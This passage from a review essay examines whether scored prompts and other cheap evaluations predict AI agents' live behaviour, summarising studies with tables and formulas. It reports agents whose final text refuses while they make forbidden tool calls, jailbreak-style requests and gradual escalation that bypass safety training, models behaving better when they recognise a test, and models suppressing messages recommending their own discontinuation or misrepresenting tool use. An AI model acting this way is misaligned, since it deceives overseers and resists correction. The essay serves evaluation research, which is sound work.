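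Much of their evidence on outputs and internal processing concerns capability. A model with tools scored 27.3% on a set of questions about time, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools, and a simple scaffold raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. These results don't show that agents have different propensities, because a model that gains the ability to delete logs may be no more inclined to delete them. Training models to reason about written safety rules before they respond made covert misbehavior less common. That result is more relevant to propensity, although a questionnaire can also let the model reason before it answers.

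Interaction is the hardest difference to remove. An agent can reach a harmful result through steps that each look harmless, and a single-step prompt contains at most one of them. In one cited experiment, conversations that escalated gradually got past GPT-4's safety training 56% of the time.

The argument is therefore strongest against prompts that briefly describe a situation and list the possible answers. A prompt saved from an agent's run, with room for reasoning and a free response, removes much of the difference in inputs, outputs and processing, but not the difference in interaction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and concede that whether scaffold-generalization holds is still an open empirical question. The four differences are a reason to expect models' answers to differ from their behavior as agents, but they don't determine how much or in which direction.

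### Deciding and predicting

A model's answer could match its behavior because the model processes a description of a situation in much the same way as the real situation. The two could also match because the model treats the situation as hypothetical and correctly predicts what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call these the direct and indirect interpretations of a questionnaire, and they doubt both.

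To predict its own behavior, a model needs accurate information about how it behaves and has to report it accurately. The text used in its initial training was written before the model existed, so it can't describe the model's behavior, and later training rarely rewards self-prediction. Models still have some self-knowledge. After suitable training, they predict their own answers better than other models do, and models trained to write insecure code can describe that tendency. But the self-prediction tests covered simple properties, such as whether an answer would be an even number. To report that it would delete the logs in 0.1% of cases, a model would need information about how it acts across all the situations that fit the description. Even then, it might give a flattering answer, deceive the questioner or answer as a character it is playing.

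A scored prompt can avoid some of these demands by ending where the agent would write its next command. The model then has to choose an action, which requires no self-knowledge, instead of predicting its own behavior in answer to "What would you do?" It may still notice that the situation is artificial.

A questionnaire could also be useful without anyone knowing why it works. Psychologists validate questionnaires by checking whether the answers correlate with behavior, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would accept similar evidence for models. They suggest checking whether the questionnaire detects a known dangerous tendency, across scaffolds and situations, in models trained to have it. Research on people gives some reason to add detail to the prompts. In one study they cite, people's answers to moral problems diverged more from their behavior when the description gave less context.

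### Refusing in text while calling a forbidden tool

A model can also contradict itself within a single run. In *Mind the GAP* (unrelated to Mahajan and colleagues' similarly titled paper), Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models in simulated workplaces such as a law office and a pharmaceutical company. The models received requests for restricted data, and most of these requests used known techniques for getting past safety training. The mock tools returned invented records.

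A program classified a run's actions as safe if the agent attempted no forbidden tool call, and its text as safe if the final message contained a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the records. A run with safe text but an unsafe action counted as a divergence. The system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, came in three versions. One was neutral, one told the agent to check that each action was authorized, and one encouraged it to call tools proactively. Each cell in the table covers about 750 runs.

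| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | Safety prompt | Tool-use prompt | Divergence: neutral | Safety prompt | Tool-use prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
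| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

Every model at least occasionally produced safe text in a run that also included a forbidden call, even with the safety prompt. GPT-5.2 was the most extreme case. With the tool-use prompt, 79% of its runs with safe text also included a forbidden call. But across all models and prompts, only about one in seven runs with a forbidden call ended in a refusal that counted as safe text. In the rest, the final message did not falsely suggest that the agent had behaved safely.

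Some of the divergences may not be contradictions. The program scored the text after the last tool call, so it counted a divergence when an agent looked at restricted data and then decided not to reveal it. In a third of the runs, the software blocked forbidden calls and returned a denial. A model that then wrote that it could not provide the data might count as refusing, even if it was only reporting the denial. The published rates imply roughly 1,000 divergences, of which 511 occurred in runs without blocking, so the runs with blocking produced about half. Leaving out the runs with blocking lowers the overall rate from about 7.5% to 5.7%.

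Cartagena and Teixeira also warn that Claude's lead came mostly from avoiding tools. It made no tool calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe in only 11% to 24%. However, making no call is often the right response to a forbidden request, so comparing only runs with calls leaves out many in which Claude behaved well.

The safety prompt helped every model. The tool-use prompt was an instruction to call tools proactively, but DeepSeek called fewer tools with it, and its share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%. A prediction based on the instruction's wording, or on the other five models, would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

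The experiment shows that a refusal in an agent's final message is poor evidence that the agent did nothing forbidden. It doesn't show whether a scored prompt would have predicted the forbidden calls, because nobody asked the models beforehand what they would do. A browser-agent study by Kumar and colleagues, which Cartagena and Teixeira cite, comes closer to testing that. A GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model refused the same requests in chat. But the agent's figure comes from requests that people had reworded, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

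### Safety training that covers only chat

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that this training usually compares short text answers, so it depends on the model carrying good behavior over from chat to tools, a generalization much like the one questionnaires need.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied standard safety training to a misaligned model. The model then behaved well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks.

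This is a serious problem for anyone who uses scored prompts to check whether training worked. If the prompts resemble the training conversations, the scores can improve while the agent's behavior stays the same, even if scores and live runs agreed before training. Developers therefore need some live runs after each important change to a model's safety training.

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models may write text and select tools through partly separate processes, and that safety training mainly affects the first, but they can't test this with their data. A simpler possibility is that the training included too few situations with tools. In that case, training on agents' actions would help, although Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that a model trained in one scaffold may still behave badly in another. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much chat and agentic behavior usually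 differ.

### Choices that models had to carry out

A model's choice is more than hypothetical if the model then has to act on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks by writing A or B on the first line of the response, then start on the chosen task. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 10 or 20 words. In another, the model chose which of two questions to answer. In a third, it chose between two professional tasks, and the researchers cut off its work after 300 tokens without warning it.

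Many preferences were strong. The difference between a model's favorite and least favorite type of question was typically large enough that it would choose the favorite 97% of the time. Models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking.

The choices were also fairly consistent, especially for more capable models. An inconsistent model might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For questions, such cycles were rarer in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67). For professional tasks, the trend was weak and not statistically significant once Wang, Lobanova and colleagues excluded models that strongly favored one position. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, favored the professional task presented first by odds of 257 to 1. Each experiment used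 a single prompt template, so even a consistent model might choose differently if the wording changed.

The experiment can't show whether these choices agree with stated ones, because the models never made the same choices without having to do the work. Researchers could easily add that condition by presenting the same pairs, asking only for a letter and comparing the answers. Since the model writes its letter before doing any work, they could also compare the option scores across the two conditions.

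Other studies do compare elicited preferences with behavior, and they find gaps:

- Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted a ranking of outcomes to each of seven models' choices between pairs. The rankings predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. But according to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, using the models' preferences as incentives had no reliable effect on how well they performed. The models may already have been doing their best, so this doesn't prove that the preferences were empty.
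- *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict their choices in the final round of several games, where planning ahead no longer matters. The predictions differed from the actual outcomes most consistently for the model's own payoff. Errors for the partner's payoff and the environment depended on the game and the model.
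- Huang and colleagues (2026), whom Wang, Lobanova and colleagues also cite, found that different models state almost identical values but often act differently from them. If so, stated values can't rank models by behavior, because there is hardly any difference between the statements to rank.

Consistent answers to scored prompts are therefore not enough to show that the prompts predict behavior, because a model that gives them can still act differently when its choice leads to work or affects a game.

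### When the model recognizes a test

Models may behave better when they suspect a test, which can distort both scored prompts and live runs. Suppose the disk-space agent deletes the logs 20% of the time when it takes the situation to be real and 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of scored prompts and 30% of live runs, the measured rates are 3.8% and 14.6%, both below the real rate of 20%. If it always suspected a test, both measured rates would be 2%, so they would match even though both were far too low.

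In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured in three ways whether GPT-5.2 recognized that it was being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any discussion of how it was being overseen. The simulated conversations in the table continue real ones with a newly generated reply.

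| Source of transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (live coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (math questions) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

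The live coding test was as easy to identify as the math questions, so giving an agent tools doesn't by itself make a test realistic. Reasoning about oversight was much more common in live coding than in math, which suggests that recognition could sometimes distort live runs more. However, identifying a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, and neither shows that behavior changed. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) does report that recognition has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

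Training can make models more likely to recognize tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about research with OpenAI, reports that signs of recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model in one training run. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview, describes a similar rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of responses that mentioned a test went from 20% to 80% on artificial scenarios much like those in its training. A later version of a model can therefore look safer partly because it recognizes more tests.

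Researchers may notice this in a live run with visible reasoning. An option score read before any reasoning contains no such evidence, so they would need to sample some full responses to the same prompts.

### Sampling the next reply from real conversations

Using real situations removes many of the signs of a test. Williams and colleagues take a conversation between a user and an existing model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have a new model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for particular kinds of misbehavior. They choose the conversations at random, so the share of bad replies estimates how often the new model will give such replies after release.

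Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts for three GPT-5 models. OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or about 6.7. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, simulating deployment correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

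For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as sampling new replies. Sampling helped mainly when rates changed substantially, giving the better estimate for 8 of 11 such categories. It also made one very large error, forecasting that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2.

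Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Using conversations with an older model mattered much less. With a perfectly reproduced environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. These results support the use of recorded states more than Gonuguntla's experiment does, in which a new model quickly left the recorded path. The difference is probably because a user's message constrains the next reply more than old shell commands constrain the next command. The models in the OpenAI study were also closely related.

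This is some of the best evidence that testing one response at a time can predict real behavior. But unlike a scored prompt, the method gives the model no list of options and lets it reason. The method also predicts rates per reply, so its success doesn't show that single steps predict the outcome of a long run.

Williams and colleagues extended the method to coding agents, whose next reply can include many tool calls. Running those calls on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict, so another model simulated the results. They gave it the original run, the matching version of the code, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. When a separate model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulator lacked the additional information, the figure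 was 11.6%.

The same approach would work for the disk-space agent if its operator could save prompts from real servers and simulate the results of commands. Outsiders usually lack such data. Estimates based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. According to OpenAI, the method also can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in about 200,000 messages.

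### Whether relative effects could transfer

A scored prompt that gives the wrong rate might still show what makes a behavior more or less likely. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured such effects in live environments in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). It varied 12 factors across 11 environments and 23 models, collecting 628,653 samples. The factors included an instruction to pursue a goal, a conflict between that goal and the company's, and a threat to replace the model. The institute tested how they affected unsanctioned behavior, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the model.

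They prefer relative effects because a rate alone has many possible explanations. If a model interferes with its own shutdown in a carefully designed scenario, it may be trying to preserve itself, or the scenario may simply be good at producing odd behavior. Changing only whether the model is under threat helps separate the two. Their statistical model is:

log-odds of the behavior = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

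The odds are the probability that the behavior happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The baseline b depends on the model and environment, and each c is the effect of one factor F. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or 33% to 50%.

If the form of the test changes only b, each factor has the same effect on the odds in scored prompts and live runs, so scored prompts can be useful even when their rates are wrong. Suppose an instruction to be careful lowers the option score for deletion from 58% to 41%, which halves the odds. The same instruction would also halve the odds in live runs, lowering a live rate of 5.8% to 3.0%.

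But changing the form of the test usually changes more than the baseline rate. In the earlier example, the agent deleted the logs in 5.8% of runs because only 10% of runs reached the point where deletion was an option. If the instruction affects only the choice at that point, the live rate falls to 4.1%, not 3.0%. The single prompt would then predict the direction of the effect correctly, but not the size of the change in odds. The instruction might also change how often the agent reaches that point, which a single prompt can't show.

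In the institute's results, when goal instructions or goal conflicts had a significant effect in a particular model and environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. A direction this consistent across environments is a good candidate for transfer to scored prompts. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that it made little difference whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose. If consequences have little influence on what models do, it may matter less that an action in a scored prompt has none. However, the environments often indicated only subtly whether the action would work, so the models may not have noticed.

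Other effects were less consistent. Adding irrelevant material to the environment increased unsanctioned behavior in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. Threats also had less consistent effects than goal conflicts. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, the safety prompt multiplied the odds of avoiding forbidden calls by about 2.3 for DeepSeek and 6 for GPT-5.2. It raised the odds for all six models, but the size of the effect in one model would have been a poor estimate of its size in another. Chat prompts fail more clearly as a stand-in after chat-only safety training, which can change a model's chat results without changing its agentic ones.

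Relative effects don't remove the problem of test recognition either. For the Claude 4.5 models, several of the factors also changed how often the model mentioned being tested, so part of their effect on behavior could come from recognition. How researchers choose scenarios can also create false effects. If they keep adjusting a scenario with a threat until the model misbehaves, they select an unusually extreme case, and removing the threat will probably reduce the misbehavior even if the threat didn't cause it. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by using random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models when they adjusted their scenarios. The same precaution makes sense for scored prompts, which are even easier to adjust until they give a striking result.

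Scored prompts would be most useful where live runs produce no unsanctioned behavior. GPT-5 produced none in 10 of the 11 environments, so the live data couldn't show which factors mattered in those environments. An option score could detect a change from 0.01% to 0.02%, but nobody has shown that such small changes predict what agents do.

The institute's main analysis did not include single prompts, so whether the effects it found transfer to them remains untested. A direct test would save prompts from the decision points in these environments, score them under each combination of factors, and compare the estimated effects with those from the live runs. It should include environments where the behavior is common enough to measure in both single prompts and live runs. It should also include models from several developers, since effects that transfer for one model family may not transfer for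 another.

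## What cheap scores do predict across models

Cheap scores have worked best for comparing many models, to predict which are likely to succeed or which behave like a model the company already trusts. A company choosing a model for the disk-space agent may need only that comparison, not each candidate's exact deletion rate.

### Measuring how different two agents are

Fujikawa and colleagues compare agents by the probabilities each agent gives to the same recorded actions. At every step of a stored trajectory, each agent's scaffold builds a prompt from the task, the observations and the earlier actions, and the model scores the recorded action by teacher forcing. This gives each agent a list of log-probabilities, one per step. The researchers subtract each agent's average from every entry in its list, then measure the distances between the lists. They call the result an Agent Behavior Map,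 because agents with similar lists lie close together.

Suppose three recorded actions have log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −6 under one agent and −3, −4 and −8 under another. Subtracting each agent's average leaves 2, 1 and −3 for both, so the distance between them is zero, even though the second agent gives every action about a seventh of the probability that the first does. A third agent with −6, −2 and −1 is far from both because it favors different actions in the same situations.

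Under certain conditions, the distance approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agents' trajectory distributions:

KL(A, B) = average of ln [ P_A(trajectory) / P_B(trajectory) ] over A's own runs

The KL divergence is zero if both agents produce every trajectory with the same probability. For a single choice between deleting the logs and asking the user, an agent that deletes 58% of the time has a divergence of 0.35 from one that deletes 20% of the time. In the other direction the divergence is 0.30, so Fujikawa and colleagues average the two. Measuring it directly means running every agent and having all the others score its runs. The map replaces this with an estimate from stored trajectories:

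KL ≈ (T / 2) × D²

Here T is the average number of steps in a stored trajectory, and D² is the average squared difference between the two agents' entries. Fujikawa and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate has at most four sources:

- The formula is accurate only for similar agents. If the log-probabilities they give to any action differ by at most ε, this error is at most ε³/6 per step.
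- The stored trajectories may differ from the agents' own runs. This error is at most λ × T_max × ε²/2, where T_max is the longest possible run and λ measures the mismatch, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).
- Subtracting the averages removes a real difference if one agent gives the recorded actions lower probabilities overall. This adds μ²/(2T), where μ is the average difference between the agents' total log-probabilities for a stored trajectory.
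- The number of stored trajectories is finite. Only this error shrinks as researchers add more.

The true divergence can't exceed T_max × ε²/2. If the stored trajectories look nothing like the agents' own runs, the second error can therefore be as large as the divergence, which makes the guarantee useless. Whether the map works for ordinary pairs of models has to be tested experimentally.

The researchers ran eight open-weight models on 988 household tasks in ALFWorld and had each model score all 7,904 trajectories. Across the 28 pairs of models, the map's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the measured divergence. But the estimates were too high by a median factor of 7.5, whether the researchers used 100 stored trajectories or 3,200. A likely cause is that the estimate squares the log ratios, which exaggerates large differences. For the agents that delete 58% and 20% of the time,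 half the average squared log ratio is 0.42, close to the true divergence of 0.35. If one agent takes an action 90% of the time and the other takes it 0.01% of the time, the same calculation gives about 38, while the true divergence is about 8.

The correlation of 0.95 is also somewhat inflated, because the stored trajectories came from the same eight models. When only two of them supplied the trajectories, the rank correlation was still 0.88, which is a better guide to how the map would perform on a new model. In both cases, the 28 pairs involve only eight models, so they contain less information than 28 independent comparisons would.

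### Predicting success without running the agent

In the larger experiment, Fujikawa and colleagues placed 100 open-weight models on the map using 500 stored ALFWorld trajectories from two models. They then predicted each model's success rate from its position and the measured success rates of the other 99. One method averaged the success rates of the nearest models. Another, ridge regression, fitted a weighted sum of the coordinates while keeping the weights small. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual success rates.

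| Environment | Model size alone | Map, nearest models | Map, regression | Map and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MiniWoB++ (small web tasks) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

On new ALFWorld tasks, predicting a new model's success rate from the nearest models, without running the new model, gave a typical error of 9 percentage points, compared with 12.6 for predictions from model size. Much of the remaining error may be noise, since a success rate measured on 50 tasks has a standard error of up to 7 points.

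The map was less useful in other environments. It was a clearly better predictor than model size on BFCL and a slightly better one on TextWorld. On MiniWoB++, the nearest-model method had a typical error of 28.2 points, slightly worse than predicting the average success rate for every model (27.5). Household trajectories probably contain little information about which models can navigate menus and fill in web forms.

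A simpler score predicted success poorly even on ALFWorld. The average log-probability that a model gave to the recorded actions had a correlation of only 0.20 with its success rate. The useful information was in the pattern across situations, which a single prompt can't show.

### Whether nearby agents act alike

Fujikawa and colleagues also checked whether neighbors on the map take similar actions in live runs. Gemma 4 31B and ten other models succeeded at one ALFWorld task. Four of Gemma's five neighbors took the same short route as Gemma, while three of the five models closest to it in size took longer ones.

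Across all 100 models, the researchers measured how many changes would turn one agent's sequence of actions into another's. The table shows how much closer a model was to its five neighbors than to the other models, in standard deviations of this distance. The last column adjusts for differences in size and success rate.

| Environment | Neighbors by size | By family | By measured success | On the map | On the map, adjusted |
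|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| TextWorld | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| BFCL | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| MiniWoB++ | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

In ALFWorld, the map was a better way to identify models that act alike than even the measured success rate. Most of this effect remained after the adjustment, and about half of that remained when the neighbors had to come from other model families. This is the best evidence that scores on recorded actions capture something about how agents behave and not only how capable they are. In the other environments, little of the effect remained after the adjustment.

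The similarity also fades with distance, and by about the 30th neighbor it is no greater than average. Readers can therefore use the map to guess which models resemble a trusted one, but not to tell how differently two distant models behave. The map was worse than the measured success rate at finding models that fail on the same tasks or make similar numbers of repeated and invalid moves.

### Adding up scaffold changes

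If each scaffold component shifted an agent's position by a fixed amount, a developer could score the components separately and predict the effect of any combination. Fujikawa and colleagues tested this with 12 models and four components: retrieving old steps, summarizing them, rewriting a plan at every step, and reasoning before each action. They added the shifts from two components and compared the sum with the measured shift from using both.

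On trajectories from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the predicted and measured shifts pointed in nearly the same direction (a median cosine of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction), but the median gap between them was 46% as large as the measured shift. The gap was 65% on SWE-bench and 97% on ALFWorld. Predicting no change would give a gap of 100%, so the addition rule was barely better than that on ALFWorld. The rule worked best for retrieval combined with planning, where the gap was 25% on both τ-bench and SWE-bench.

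This test compares scores with other scores, so it doesn't show that a combined scaffold would change what an agent does in live runs by the predicted amount. The method also requires a model's log-probabilities for text supplied to it, so the study covers only open-weight models and leaves out the Claude and GPT models that many companies use.

### Predicting agent scores from ordinary questions

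Ordinary test questions can also predict agent scores, and they work with closed models because they need only the model's answers. *PACE* starts with 19 benchmarks on subjects such as math, short programs, planning and web-page screenshots, and selects 100 questions for each agent benchmark. It chooses some by how strongly success on the question correlates with the agent score across models. It chooses the rest by multiplying that correlation by the question's leverage, which measures how much the question contributes to the main patterns of right and wrong answers across models. A regression then converts a model's answers into a predicted agent score.

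The study tested 14 models, all in the same scaffold, OpenHands. It repeated both the selection and the regression with one model left out at a time. Apart from GAIA, the agent benchmarks involve fixing software bugs or writing tests that expose them.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
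| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

At the listed prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a full run of SWE-bench Verified costs about $595, while most of the ordinary questions cost less than two cents each. Predicting equally well from a random sample of the agent tasks would cost a developer roughly 100 times as much as using the questions. But the developer saves money only on the new model, because someone first has to run the other models on the agent benchmark.

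A method can have a small average error and still rank models poorly. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard regression method called Lasso had an average error of only 2.8 points, but its ranking was close to random (rank correlation 0.15). The 14 models probably have similar scores on this benchmark, so almost any reasonable guess is close. The rank correlation of 0.67 is more informative, but with 14 models its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The correlation also falls to 0.39 without one refinement, which trains the regression on resampled agent scores.

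The models left out weren't entirely new, either. The 14 include pairs of close relatives, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Kimi K2 and K2.5, and MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5, so when the test leaves out one of these, the other remains in the data. A model from a new developer, or one with an unusual training method, would be a harder test.

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) predicts agent performance from tests of base models, which haven't yet learned to follow instructions and can't run as agents. It turns successful agent trajectories into questions. For example, a model is given the first steps of a bug fix and has to choose the plan that comes next, or give the command the agent should run. The wrong plans among the choices come from later steps of the same trajectory. Other questions cover setting up software and researching a topic on the web.

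The base models' scores on these questions correlated strongly with their finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU correlated only weakly with SWE-bench Verified scores. But the two comparisons used partly different models, because the base versions of at least four models in the second were not public. Some of the difference between the correlations may come from the choice of models.

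The questions most like a scored step may not have helped predict agent performance. The correlation became stronger when Qin and colleagues removed the questions with the longest prompts, which included choosing the next plan and writing the next command in a bug fix. The base version of GLM-4.5 wrote the correct next command in 0% of cases and chose the right plan in 34%, compared with 28% and 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Yet the finished version of GLM-4.5 was among the strongest models on SWE-bench Verified. Qin and colleagues suggest that some base models handle long prompts poorly. Later training can evidently fix such weaknesses, so a low score on a base model may be a poor guide to how well the agent built from it will perform.

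### What general capability can explain

Some of the questions that predict agent scores have little to do with the agent's task. At least 63 of the 100 questions that *PACE* selected to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified involve visual puzzles or web-page screenshots, even though that benchmark contains only text and code. According to the paper, these questions separate frontier models most sharply. Models that are better at visual puzzles also tend to be better at fixing bugs. Similarly, base models' scores on web-research questions in *APTBench* correlated strongly with their later success at fixing bugs.

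This pattern can produce a high correlation even if the cheap score measures nothing specific to agents. Suppose that each of a model's two scores is the sum of its general capability and a separate skill, and that the two skills are unrelated. If general capability has a standard deviation of G across models, and each skill has a standard deviation of S, the correlation between the scores is:

correlation = G² / (G² + S²)

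With a G of 20 points and an S of 10, the correlation is 0.80, which is high enough for a company to use the single-step score to avoid the weakest models. But the score would not measure the skill that makes one model a better agent than another of equal capability. For example, if a developer trained a model to recover from errors, the model's agent score could rise while its single-step score stayed the same.

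Adding the behavior map to model size raised the correlation on ALFWorld from 0.63 to 0.82, so the map's predictive power doesn't come from size alone. But size is a crude measure of capability. The 100 models include two of similar size, CodeLlama 34B from 2023 and Gemma 4 31B from 2026. A score on a general benchmark would be a harder baseline to beat, and Fujikawa and colleagues did not include one. *PACE* also doesn't compare its 100 selected questions with a single general-capability score. Its average rank correlation was about as high with 25 questions (0.83) as with 100 (0.81), as we would expect if many of the questions measure the same thing.

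### Why the correlation weakens among similar models

In the formula above, shrinking G from 20 points to 5 lowers the correlation from 0.80 to 0.20. The single-step score measures each model as well as before, but the models now differ mostly in their separate skills. Developers often face this situation because they usually choose between a few strong models or versions of one model.

Qin and colleagues report that six models whose base versions scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. MMLU can still separate a weak model from a strong one, but it can't rank these six.

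Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, report weak correlations between models' scores on long-text tests and their performance as agents, even though agents clearly need to work with very long prompts. They gave ten models three tests of understanding or retrieving information in long texts. They also ran the models as agents on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks, with the tools for every kind of task available at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average on the long-text tests (68.8) but averaged only 32.4 as an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 48.8 on the long-text tests and 45.0 as an agent.

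Li and colleagues' correlations are hard to interpret because they don't account for which model scored higher. For each pair of models, the researchers took the absolute difference in scores on each kind of test, then correlated those differences. If one model leads another by 10 points on the long-text tests and trails it by 10 points as an agent, both differences are recorded as 10, which looks like perfect agreement.

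The ordinary correlation between the published averages is 0.46, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8 because there are only ten models. The correlation drops to 0.21 without GPT-5, which did well on both kinds of test. It was 0.69 when the agents had only the tools designed for each task, so the tool list may also affect how well long-text scores predict agent performance. These data show that long-text scores are an unreliable way to choose an agent, but they don't establish that the two abilities are unrelated.

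*TrajLong* (2026) controls better for general capability, because it compares five variants of one 14-billion-parameter model. Scores on MRCR, one of the long-text tests that Li and colleagues used, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with success on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark. The correlation was −0.56 with SealQA, another search benchmark, and was also negative with two coding benchmarks. Scores on a test of combining evidence from many documents had a correlation of 0.70 with SWE-bench Verified.

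These opposite signs could mean that each agent task depends on a different long-text skill, but five models are too few to tell. Two unrelated rankings of five models would show a correlation of at least 0.70, positive or negative, nearly a quarter of the time. A developer comparing five training runs with a cheap score faces the same problem, and should test the top few as agents before choosing one.

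### Why a correlation doesn't give a rate

A proxy can rank models well and still get every rate wrong, so both the map and *PACE* needed live results from other models to set the scale of their predictions.

That calibration is also much harder for rare behavior. An error of 9 percentage points is acceptable when success rates range from 20% to 80%, but it would make the prediction worthless if most agents delete the logs without permission in 0% to 3% of runs. A method could have a smaller error on rare behavior, but showing that would require enough live runs to measure the rare rates.

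General capability may not predict propensity well, either. A more capable agent usually solves more tasks, but it could delete the logs more often because it acts more decisively, or less often because it notices that someone needs them. Two equally capable models can therefore have very different deletion rates. In a correlation across models, these differences appear as scatter around the trend, but someone worried about one agent needs to know about them.

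None of these studies tried to predict how often an agent does something harmful. The closest evidence is that models that are neighbors on the map use similar types of action in household tasks. A company could estimate a model's deletion rate by running its five nearest neighbors on the disk-space task and averaging their rates, but nobody has tested this. It could easily fail if the stored trajectories contain no decision that resembles deleting someone's files.

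### Checks before relying on a proxy

A proxy score should first predict results for models that were not used to choose its questions or fit its formula. Leaving out a whole model family at a time is better than leaving out one model, because models in the same family often behave alike. The semi-online scores for phone agents were hard to judge partly because several of the systems were versions of one model.

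The score should also work in environments that weren't used to build it. A proxy fitted to household tasks may predict performance on other household tasks, but the MiniWoB++ result is a reason not to assume it will predict success on web pages. If the score will be used with a new scaffold, the test should include one too, because Ndzomga's predictions were less accurate with a new scaffold.

Finally, the score should predict agent behavior better than model size or, preferably, a single measure of general capability does. If it doesn't, it may still be a quick way to estimate capability, but it adds no information specific to agents. The three methods meet these requirements to different degrees.

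| Method | Models left out | New environments | Capability baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujikawa and colleagues | One of 100 at a time | Regression beats size in two of three | Size and model family |
| *PACE* | One of 14 at a time | None, as it fits each benchmark separately | None |
| Qin and colleagues | None, as there is no fitted formula | Web-research questions track bug fixing | General benchmarks, with partly different models |

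A researcher could apply the same checks to the disk-space prompt by scoring it on many models, running each model live, and comparing the option scores with the actual deletion rates. The comparison should adjust for general capability, for example by testing whether models with unusually high option scores for their capability also delete the logs unusually often. If the correlation after this adjustment is 0.5, detecting it with 80% probability would take about 30 models. This estimate is for independent models with accurately measured deletion rates, so a study would need more models if it included several versions of the same one or ran each live only a few times.

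## How good a standard the live run is

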